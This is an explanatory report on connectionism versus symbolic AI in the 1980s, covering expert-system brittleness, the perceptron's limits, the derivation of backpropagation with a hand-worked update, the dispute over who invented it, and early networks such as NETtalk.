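# Connectionism and backpropagation in the AI forecasts of the 1980s

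## AI research in the mid-1980s

AI researchers in the 1980s had two rival approaches to building a thinking machine. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by rules, search or logic. Connectionism models thought with networks of simple neuron-like units and stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them. Symbolic AI had most of the funding, the leading laboratories and nearly all the commercial products. Connectionism had been out of favour since the late 1960s and regained wide attention in 1986 with backpropagation, a procedure for training multi-layer networks. Forecasts of human-level AI made between about 1983 and 1990 therefore came while the field was again arguing about its foundations, and many of them depend on which approach the forecaster believed in.

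Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly what a person can do intellectually. Writers in the 1980s used looser phrases, such as "truly intelligent machines" or "humanlike intelligence". The term "artificial general intelligence" came later, and Mark Gubrud usually gets credit for first using it, in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security.

In this report, a forecast is a date or range of dates for human-level AI, or a stated judgment about which approach would lead to it. Judgments without a year count because researchers often committed to them more firmly than to dates. A researcher who would not name a decade might still claim that no extension of rule-based programs could ever reach human-level AI, and later events could support or refute that claim.

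### Symbols and search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University gave symbolic AI its standard theoretical statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), their lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and arranges them into structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object when the machine, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. Some expressions designate processes, and the machine interprets such an expression when it carries out the process. As Newell and Simon intended, a general-purpose computer running Lisp, the usual programming language of AI research, comes very close to meeting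 this definition.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis was that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They claimed that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence, with the same scope as human action (sufficiency). They also claimed that any system with general intelligence, including the human brain, would prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system (necessity).

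If the sufficiency claim is true, human-level AI needs no new kind of machine, only more memory and better organised programs. A connectionist network that reached human-level intelligence would not alone refute the necessity claim, because a defender could reply that the network must be manipulating symbols somewhere inside.

Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that might be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence was twenty years of programs that played games, solved puzzles and interpreted scenes. To argue that such systems are necessary, they relied on psychology, where researchers had people think aloud while solving problems and then wrote programs that reproduced the steps. They also cited what they called negative evidence, the absence of any specific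 competing hypothesis. They considered two schools of psychology, behaviourism and Gestalt theory, but found both too vague to count as competitors.

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. On their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess the test is easy, because anyone can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. A program therefore has to generate moves, replies, and replies to the replies, and then score the resulting positions by approximate measures. If every position allows thirty moves, looking six moves ahead gives 30⁶, or 729 million, positions, and each further move multiplies the total by thirty. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which branches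 of this tree of moves to explore first, and heuristic search is search guided by such rules.

The symbolic approach had strong institutional support. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that four of the first ten Turing Award winners were AI specialists, and that all four (Newell, Simon, Marvin Minsky of MIT and John McCarthy of Stanford) favoured this approach. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh also doubts the common story that AI shrank in the 1970s, noting that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Funding for expert systems then grew into what he describes as a spectacular bubble in the early 1980s.

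### An expert system's rule, and why it breaks

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules collected from human specialists. A well-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections. One of its rules, put into English, is that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is a *Bacteroides*.

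Suppose a laboratory reports exactly these findings for a patient. The program compares each condition with the facts it has stored about that patient, finds that all three hold, and records *Bacteroides* as a possible identity with a certainty factor of 0.6. *Details of the Consultation System*, a description of MYCIN's design, explains that certainty factors run from −1 to +1. They let a rule express a tendency where strict logic would allow only an implication. If the laboratory had instead found an organism that grows in oxygen, the rule would not apply. If the organism's identity was still uncertain, a neighbouring rule would apply and give a conclusion about its class at 0.8. A large part of the appeal was that a doctor could read either rule and dispute it.

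The expert system MYCIN did not represent the fact that bacteria are living things that grow and reproduce, and a user who typed in that the patient was dead got back only "unrecognized response". McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called programs like this "brittle". He granted that they often performed impressively within their specialities, but said they were hard to extend beyond what their designers originally intended because they lacked common sense.

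One might hope to cure brittleness by adding rules. David Waltz, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, explained why this is difficult in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, an essay he published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1988. He began with a rule that looks safe:

bird(x) → fly(x)

Penguins and ostriches cannot fly, so the programmer amends it:

bird(x) and not flightless(x) → fly(x)

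Waltz took from McCarthy the point that, for any general rule, someone can describe a situation in which the rule no longer holds. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The rule that birds can fly, for example, fails for a bird that is dead, has pinioned wings, has its feet stuck in cement, or has had an electric shock every time it tried to fly. Waltz saw no way to complete the list of exceptions.

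The rule that birds fly is sometimes wrong if the programmer leaves out the exceptions, but if they are written in as conditions, the program cannot conclude that an ordinary sparrow flies until someone specifies that its feet are not set in cement. Some logicians proposed nonmonotonic logic, in which a program may assume the normal case and retract the conclusion if later information contradicts it. Waltz was pessimistic about that too. He also raised the related frame problem, which is how to determine which stored facts still hold after something in the world changes.

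Waltz declared his bias as an advocate of new approaches. He also worked for Thinking Machines, a company that built massively parallel computers suited to them. His bird example is good evidence that a list of exceptions can't be finished by hand, but not that a network would handle a bird in cement any better. He also made the more practical complaints that specialists are often unaware of using rules, which makes it hard to collect rules from them, and that nobody knew how to check a large set of rules for gaps and contradictions.

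### Neural networks and the perceptron

A neural network computes with connected units rather than written rules. Each unit receives numbers from other units and multiplies each by a weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences another. It adds up the results and, in the simplest version, switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The sum exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes the logical function "and".

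Nobody could choose the weights by hand in a network with thousands of units, and researchers hoped that a training procedure would set them from examples. Waltz listed two further attractions, that a trained network can produce a whole pattern from a fragment and that it keeps working after some of its units fail.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built the best-known early network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 input units in a 20-by-20 grid called the retina, 512 association units, and 8 output units. Each association unit received fixed connections from at most 40 points of the retina. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units, which is why people call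 the perceptron a one-layer network although it has three groups of units.

If an output unit stays off when it should be on, the training procedure raises the weights on its connections from the association units that were active. If the unit comes on when it should be off, the procedure lowers those weights. If the unit is right, the procedure changes nothing. When some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, the procedure is guaranteed to find one after a finite number of corrections. For some tasks, however, no such setting exists.

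### Exclusive-or and the limits of one layer

The smallest of these tasks is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Connect the two inputs directly to one output unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. The unit switches on when its sum exceeds θ, so the four cases impose four conditions:

- both inputs off, output off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, output on: w₁ > θ
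- only the second on, output on: w₂ > θ
- both inputs on, output off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no weights and threshold satisfy all the conditions. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

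Adding a single hidden unit, one that is neither input nor output, lets the network compute exclusive-or. In Olazaran's example, the hidden unit computes "and" and feeds the output unit with a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
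| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what one-layer networks can compute. A perceptron can compute exclusive-or, although the book is often summarised as proving otherwise. It needs an association unit connected to both inputs, which can act as the hidden unit in the table. The theorems concern how many connections such a unit needs as the number of inputs grows. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. They proved that parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points is odd, requires an order equal to the number of points in the whole retina. Exclusive-or is the two-point case of parity. On the Mark 1, parity would require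 a unit with 400 connections, but a unit could have at most 40.

Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for connectedness, the task of telling whether all the active points belong to one unbroken figure. The order required grows without limit as the retina grows, and a 100-by-100 retina needs association units that each take in many hundreds of points. The perceptron had attracted interest because it combined many small, local observations in parallel, but these tasks required observations that were not local. An ordinary serial program can easily compute parity by counting the active points.

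Many AI researchers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, a reading Papert (1988) himself later complained of. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was already becoming an established field with its own money and authority. The book's part in the loss of funding is less clear. According to Olazaran's interviews for the 1991 thesis, much of the decline came before the book. A network group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966, and an official of the Office of Naval Research recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Olazaran also connected the episode with Newell and Simon's negative evidence. Symbolic AI could appear to have no serious competitor in 1975 partly because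 the perceptron's supporters had lost the argument a few years earlier.

The theorems did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks would be "sterile", and they allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful learning theorem. Researchers had known since the early 1960s that hidden units would overcome some of the limits of a single layer, but they did not know how to train them. An example of exclusive-or specifies the correct value for the output unit but not for the hidden unit, so when the answer is wrong there is no obvious way to tell whether the weights leading into the hidden unit contributed to the error, or by how much. This is a case of the credit assignment problem, which is to determine how much each internal part of a system contributed to its result. Backpropagation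 is a method of solving it for layered networks.

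## How backpropagation works and who developed it

Training a network by backpropagation is like walking downhill through a landscape in which each point is a setting of the network's weights and the height of the ground is the error at that setting. Gradient descent starts somewhere in this landscape and takes many small steps, each in the direction in which the ground falls most steeply. Each step requires the slope for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes when that weight alone changes. A crude way to find a slope is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in error. With ten thousand weights, this takes ten thousand extra runs for a single step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one run forwards through the network and one calculation backwards, and the backward calculation takes about as much computation as the forward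 run.

Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. The output of a perceptron's threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on it, and the slope at the threshold is infinite. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams replaced the jump with an S-shaped curve in their 1986 book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*.

### The forward and backward passes

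The simplest case is a network in layers, with input units at the bottom, output units at the top and one or more layers of hidden units between them. Each unit sends its output only to higher layers. In the forward pass, every unit j adds up what it receives:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ oᵢ + bⱼ

Here oᵢ is the output of unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and Σᵢ means the sum over all units i that feed unit j. The bias bⱼ is a threshold with its sign reversed, so a threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a bias of −1.5. The unit then converts its total input into an output between 0 and 1:

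oⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−netⱼ))

where e is about 2.718. This is the logistic function. A total of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0.

At the top, one compares the outputs with the values they should have had:

E = ½ Σⱼ (tⱼ − oⱼ)²

E is the error on this training example, and tⱼ is the target, or correct value, for output unit j. Squaring the difference makes an output that is too high count as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The ½ only cancels a 2 that appears when one calculates the slope.

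The backward pass relies on the chain rule of calculus. If A affects B and B affects C, the rate at which C changes with A is the product of the two separate rates. A weight affects the error by changing the total input of the unit it leads to, so

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂netⱼ × ∂netⱼ/∂wⱼᵢ

where ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ stands for the slope of the error with respect to the weight. The second factor on the right is simply oᵢ, because the weight multiplies oᵢ in the sum. The first factor, with its sign reversed, is the error term of unit j, and its usual symbol is δⱼ. It measures how fast the error would fall if the unit's total input rose.

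For an output unit, the error term is

δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ(1 − oⱼ)

The first part is the distance from the target. The second part, oⱼ(1 − oⱼ), is the slope of the S-shaped curve, which is steepest at an output of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 or 1. Units with outputs near 0.5 therefore change the most.

A hidden unit has no target, but it can affect the error only through the units it feeds, and the calculation has already produced error terms for those. Its own error term is

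δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) × Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

where k runs over the units that receive the output of unit j. Each of them passes back its own error term, multiplied by the weight of the connection. This formula is the solution to the credit assignment problem for layered networks. One applies it to the layer just below the output, then to the layer below that, and so on down.

Finally, each weight changes by

Δwⱼᵢ = η δⱼ oᵢ

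where η is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the step. Biases change by the same rule, as if each were a weight from a unit that is always on.

### One update by hand

The example network has two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output unit. The training example is the exclusive-or case with a first input of 1, a second input of 0 and a target of 1. The starting weights are arbitrary, the learning rate is 0.5, and all biases stay at zero to keep the arithmetic short.

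Hidden unit A has a weight of 0.2 from the first input and −0.1 from the second. Its total input is 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.2, and its output is 0.550. Hidden unit B has weights of −0.3 and 0.1, so its total is −0.3 and its output is 0.426. The output unit has a weight of 0.3 from A and −0.2 from B. Its total is 0.3 × 0.550 − 0.2 × 0.426 = 0.080, which gives an output of 0.520. The error is ½ × (1 − 0.520)² = 0.115.

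The backward pass starts at the output unit:

- output unit: (1 − 0.520) × 0.520 × 0.480 = 0.1198
- hidden unit A: 0.550 × 0.450 × 0.1198 × 0.3 = 0.0089
- hidden unit B: 0.426 × 0.574 × 0.1198 × (−0.2) = −0.0059

B's error term is negative because its connection to the output unit is negative. The output is too low and B is holding it down, so B should become less active. Multiplying each error term by the learning rate and by the sender's output gives the changes:

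| Connection | Sender's output | Receiver's error term | Change | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | 0.0089 | +0.0044 | 0.2 | 0.2044 |
| Second input to A | 0 | 0.0089 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| First input to B | 1 | −0.0059 | −0.0029 | −0.3 | −0.3029 |
| Second input to B | 0 | −0.0059 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A to output | 0.550 | 0.1198 | +0.0329 | 0.3 | 0.3329 |
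| B to output | 0.426 | 0.1198 | +0.0255 | −0.2 | −0.1745 |

With the new weights, the same input gives an output of 0.527, and the error falls from 0.115 to 0.112. The second input's weights do not change because that input was 0 and did not affect the output. The other three cases of exclusive-or require different weight changes, so a network needs many sweeps through all four. Rumelhart and colleagues describe one run, also with a learning rate of 0.5, in which a network with a single hidden unit took 558 sweeps.

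Such small steps make training slow, but larger ones can overshoot. The error landscape often contains long ravines with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, and a large step lands on the opposite side instead of further along. The remedy in the 1986 work was momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change to the present one:

Δwⱼᵢ(n+1) = η δⱼ oᵢ + α Δwⱼᵢ(n)

Here n counts the updates and α is a number between 0 and 1, usually about 0.9. Successive changes across the ravine have opposite signs and largely cancel, while changes along the floor have the same sign and build up. If the slope never changed, the steps would grow towards ten times their original size with an α of 0.9, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10.

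The starting weights also have to differ from one another. If two hidden units began with identical weights, they would receive identical error terms, change in the same way and remain copies of each other. Small random starting weights prevent this.

### Earlier discoveries

Neural network researchers came close to this method in the early 1960s. Rosenblatt wrote of a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962, according to the history essay *backstory of backpropagation*. He sent error signals from the output units back to the hidden units, but he set the signals by rough rules instead of derivatives. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used gradient descent to train one layer of weights, in a procedure that researchers later called the delta rule. They measured the error before the threshold, where it was still smooth. In two-layer networks, they kept threshold units in the hidden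 layer, and they never found a way to train both layers together. Widrow later said that "we would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop."

Control engineers had the idea at about the same time. They calculated how to adjust the controls of a moving system, such as a vehicle, to reduce a quantity measured over its whole path, working backwards from the end of the path. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber credits Kelley (1960) and Bryson (1961) with this continuous form of backpropagation, and Dreyfus (1962) with a derivation that uses only the chain rule.

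Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the modern form of the method behind backpropagation, for computer programs, in his master's thesis at Helsinki in 1970. A computer rounds the result of each step in a long calculation, and he wanted to know how much each rounding contributed to the error in the final answer. This is a credit assignment problem with roundings in place of weights. His procedure works backwards from the final answer, applying the chain rule at each step. Mathematicians call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of such techniques, explains that backpropagation is essentially reverse mode applied to a network together with its error function.

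Linnainmaa had an efficient general algorithm and working code for it, but his work did not involve neural networks. His thesis was in Finnish, and *backstory of backpropagation* found almost no citations of it before the 2010s, although he published a related paper in English in 1976. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, repeats Linnainmaa's recollection that the idea came to him one sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park, but adds that several people in various fields had suggested the technique since the late 1960s, if not earlier.

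Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted from the start to train multi-layer networks. In a 1993 interview he recalled that he proposed the method to his examiners in about 1971 and they did not believe him. He then asked Minsky for support and explained that the method needed units with smooth outputs. Minsky replied that biologists said a neuron produces only 1s and 0s, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. When Werbos wrote up a simplified version, the committee told him that it would work but was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

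Werbos finally received the degree in 1974 for a thesis that applied his method to a statistical model of nationalism, which the political scientist Karl Deutsch had been unable to fit to his data. This was a real application of the algorithm, but not to a neural network. In his critique, Schmidhuber dates the first published application to neural networks to a 1982 paper by Werbos. Werbos is the main source for most of this story, but the computer scientist Laveen Kanal independently confirmed that the thesis was easy to overlook. Werbos lent him a copy in 1975, and it disappeared under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title, *Beyond Regression*, had mentioned training multi-layer neural networks.

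In 1985 David Parker described a similar procedure, which he named "learning-logic", and Yann LeCun presented another at a conference in France. Both men applied their procedures to neuron-like units, which Linnainmaa's thesis had not done. Rumelhart and colleagues credited Parker with independently deriving a similar rule and LeCun with studying a "roughly similar" scheme. They also adopted Parker's point that such a network is in effect a parallel computer that programs itself from examples, which was attractive because parallel computers were notoriously hard to program. In 1986 Rumelhart's group reached more readers than either man had, with a two-volume book and a paper in *Nature*.

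### The PDP group and the Boltzmann machine

After a conference in June 1979, David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, decided to spend five years finding out what neural networks could do. He planned daily meetings with his fellow psychologist James McClelland and with Geoffrey Hinton, who was coming to San Diego as a postdoctoral researcher. The circle around them became the PDP Research Group, named after parallel distributed processing, its term for connectionist computation. Rumelhart and McClelland edited the group's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Rumelhart and Hinton wrote its chapter on backpropagation with Ronald Williams, who was also at San Diego.

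Rumelhart found the method in 1982 by asking how to extend Widrow and Hoff's delta rule to hidden units, and at first it impressed almost nobody. Hinton told him it would not work because identical hidden units would never become different. He also said it would get stuck in local minima, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, Rumelhart had slides ready on both backpropagation and competitive learning, a scheme in which hidden units develop without targets. At the last minute he chose to talk about competitive learning.

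Hinton preferred an approach that came from physics. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield had described a network without layers, in which every unit connects to every other and each weight is the same in both directions. In the usual version, each unit is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern, one looks at every pair of units and adds 1 to their shared weight if they have the same value in the pattern, or subtracts 1 if they differ. To recall a pattern, one picks units one at a time and sets each to +1 if its weighted input is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Hopfield defined an energy for the whole network:

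H = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of unit i. No such update can raise the energy, so the network must eventually settle. If it holds only a few patterns, they lie at low points, and a damaged copy of one of them usually slides into the complete version. But a Hopfield network has no hidden units, so it can recall patterns without being able to form new features of them.

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, added hidden units and randomness, and published the result with David Ackley in 1985 as the Boltzmann machine. Each unit switches on with a probability that rises with its total input, so the network can sometimes climb out of a shallow dip. Learning has two phases. In the first, one holds the visible units at the values of a training example and records how often each pair of units is on together. In the second, one lets the network run freely and records the same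 thing. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε (pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where ε is a learning rate and pᵢⱼ and p′ᵢⱼ are the proportions of time that units i and j are on together in the first and second phases. The rule is simple and uses only information available at the connection itself, and Hinton at first thought that it must be how the brain works. In a 1995 interview he still called it "the nicest piece of theory I'll ever do."

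The rule was noisy because each proportion is an estimate from a random sample, and the difference between two such estimates is often smaller than the error in either. The rule also assumes that the network has time to reach equilibrium. As the weights grew during training, it no longer did, and networks that had been improving started to get worse. Hinton spent more than a year on these problems. Sejnowski tried backpropagation soon after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983, and found it about ten times as fast as anything he could do with a Boltzmann machine. According to Artibrains' *Learning by Backpropagating Errors*, Hinton and Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational discoveries that enabled machine learning with neural networks.

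Hinton came back to backpropagation as a last resort. None of his ten or so students would program it, because they thought the idea that neurons send each other real numbers was absurd. He wrote the program himself over a weekend and first tested it on a network that had to encode eight patterns in three hidden units. He expected to see the eight binary codes from 000 to 111, did not find them in the weights, and concluded that the method had failed. Then he noticed that the error was zero, because the network had learned a different code that used values between 0 and 1.

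These accounts come from interviews about ten years after the events, and some of their dates are unreliable. Rumelhart placed the *Nature* paper in the autumn of 1985, but the journal received it in May 1986 and published it that October. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) did circulate the book chapter earlier, as a technical report in September 1985. Anyone forecasting the future of AI in 1983 or 1984 was therefore very unlikely to have heard of the method, even though Linnainmaa and Werbos had described it a decade or more earlier.

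### The experiments in *Nature*

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) aimed to show that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features of a task without anyone specifying those features. The paper reports two experiments.

The first task was to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six binary inputs. The pattern 101101, for example, is symmetrical about its centre and 101100 is not. A network with no hidden units can't do this, because a single input gives no evidence about whether the pattern is symmetrical. The network that learned the task had two hidden units and one output unit. It started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and took 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible patterns, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9.

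The solution was neater than anything the network's designers had thought of. The weights from the six inputs to the first hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Inputs in mirror positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the sum for 101101 was 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. The second hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed, so it too received zero. Negative biases kept both hidden units off when the sum was zero, and a positive bias switched the output unit on when they were off. For 101100, the first hidden unit received 14.2 and came on, which turned the output unit off. The sizes of the weights were roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one half produced a different sum, and only its mirror image on the other half could cancel it.

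The second task used two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and identically shaped family trees. Each fact was a triple made up of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as "Colin, aunt, Margaret". Twelve relationships, from father to niece, gave 104 triples. The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to switch on the unit for the second person. Its input layer had 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, and each group fed its own six hidden units. Above them were a central layer of 12 units, another layer of 6, and an output layer with one unit for each possible answer. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the triples for 1,500 sweeps, and it correctly completed the four they had held back as a test.

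They then examined the six hidden units that received the first person's name. One mainly distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of this information, since it represented each person only as a separate unit. Most of the six units ignored nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian produced similar patterns of activity, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

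The test used only four triples, and real families are not exact copies of one another, so the result is weak evidence about how well such networks generalise. It is better evidence about what they can learn to represent. A symbolic program would answer the question about Colin's aunt with a rule such as "a parent's sister is an aunt". A programmer would have to write that rule and supply the concept of a parent, whereas the network learned something like the concept of a generation from examples alone. Anyone can read such a rule, but the researchers had to draw diagrams of the network's weights to find out what it had learned.

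### Local minima and biological realism

The *Nature* paper ends with two reservations. The first is that "gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a global minimum." Unlike the perceptron procedure, backpropagation can stop in a local minimum even when a solution exists. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this happened very rarely, and only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They suggested that extra connections add dimensions to the error landscape, which provide ways around the barriers.

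The book chapter describes the cases behind this claim. In hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues saw two failures, both in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. In the example they described, the network got two of the four cases right and gave 0.5 for the other two, and thousands more presentations didn't change the result. Adding two-bit binary numbers was much harder. With two hidden units, the minimum for the task, training went wrong about half the time because the wrong hidden unit took on the first part of the task. The network then gave 4 as the sum of 3 and 3 but got all the other sums right. Adding one more hidden unit prevented this failure every time. More hidden units also sped up learning. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that exclusive-or took an average of about 245 presentations to learn with two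 hidden units and about 120 with 32.

Rumelhart and colleagues concluded from results like these that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism of 1969 about multi-layer networks was "misplaced". They had good grounds for saying that hidden units were trainable, but they had no theorem, only experience with small problems. The networks they trained on parity, for instance, had no more than eight inputs. The hidden units in these networks were connected to the whole input, so the results do not conflict with Minsky and Papert's theorem about parity. In 1986 it was still unknown whether the method would work as well on large problems.

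The second reservation is that the procedure, in its current form, is "not a plausible model of learning in brains." In the formula for hidden units, error signals travel backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards, and nobody knew how nerve fibres could do this. Rumelhart and colleagues still thought their results justified looking for more realistic forms of gradient descent. The field's most successful training method did not resemble anything biologists had found in the brain. Engineers could ignore this, but it was a more serious problem for forecasters who supported connectionism because the brain works that way.

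### The dispute over priority

Schmidhuber has argued since at least 2014 that the wrong people get credit for backpropagation. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he complained of misleading histories and traced the method back to the early 1960s. In 2015 he criticised a review of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, saying they had cited their own papers on backpropagation and a few others but not its inventors. When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber objected that the press release credited Hinton with other people's inventions. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes the principle behind his case, that a person who reinvents a method and later learns of the earlier work must say so, and that someone who popularises a method should get credit for popularising it but not for inventing it.

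Hinton answered, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three authors had not known the history when they first published. Hinton claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made the method popular. In 1995, Rumelhart had counted at least three independent discoveries, conceded that "maybe we should have done better scholarship", and said that earlier discoverers had not done much with the idea.

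The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The documents support Schmidhuber's account of who came first, and Hinton accepts it. The *Nature* paper called backpropagation "a new learning procedure" and credited Parker and LeCun, but it didn't mention Linnainmaa or Werbos. Hinton's claim about popularity is also plausible. *Connectionist ideas and algorithms*, an overview for computer scientists, gave several reasons for the revival of neural networks, including faster computers, and ranked the discovery of powerful learning algorithms as the most important. The two sides still dispute whether Hinton and his colleagues corrected the record soon enough and prominently enough once they knew of the earlier work.

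The essay *backstory of backpropagation* names Werbos as the person who most deserves to be called the originator, on the grounds that he was early and that neural network researchers took up his work after 1982. The second reason is doubtful for the version of backpropagation that became famous, because Rumelhart said in the essay's main source that he had known nothing of Werbos's work.

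## What neural networks had shown by 1989

The two networks in the 1986 *Nature* paper solved small puzzles that researchers had made up for them. Other networks of the period worked on real data, and three of the best known dealt with English spelling, English verbs and handwritten postcodes. These networks were much of the evidence forecasters had in the late 1980s for judging whether connectionism could lead to human-level AI.

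### NETtalk

English spelling suits a learning system because it mixes regularities with exceptions. The letter "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that learned to convert letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The reported results came from training it by backpropagation.

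The text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network has to give the phoneme for the middle letter. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 is on at a time. The resulting 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most of the output units stand for features of a sound, such as where in the mouth the speaker makes it, and five encode stress and syllable boundaries. The program then chooses the phoneme whose features best match the output. The network has 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections, or 18,629 weights including a threshold for each of the 309 units.

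Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained the network on 1,024 words from a transcript of a young child talking. Early in training it could distinguish vowels from consonants but produced only one vowel and one consonant, so it seemed to babble. After 10 passes its speech was understandable, and after 50 it got 95% of the phonemes right. On another 439 words from the same child, with no further training, it got 78% of the phonemes right.

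They also trained networks of different sizes on the 1,000 most common words in a 20,012-word pocket dictionary. A network with no hidden units reached at most 82%, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The larger network then scored 77% on the whole dictionary without more training, and 90% after five training passes through it.

These are percentages of phonemes, not words. If errors fell independently, a network that got 90% of phonemes right would pronounce only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of six-letter words without a mistake. The network scored 90% on words it had trained on, so the 77% and 78% better measure how well it handled new ones. Sejnowski reported that in later, unpublished experiments, a network with an 11-letter window scored 92% on 2,000 new words after training on 18,000.

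People could hear NETtalk improve, which made it an effective demonstration, but the voice came from DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser. Sejnowski and Rosenberg bypassed the part of DECtalk that converts letters to phonemes and fed it the network's phonemes instead. That part used a large look-up table for common and irregular words and hand-written rules for the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the two designs but not their accuracy, so NETtalk's scores are not evidence that learning worked better than hand-written rules. More generally, the physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) what other techniques could achieve the same objectives, and how well.

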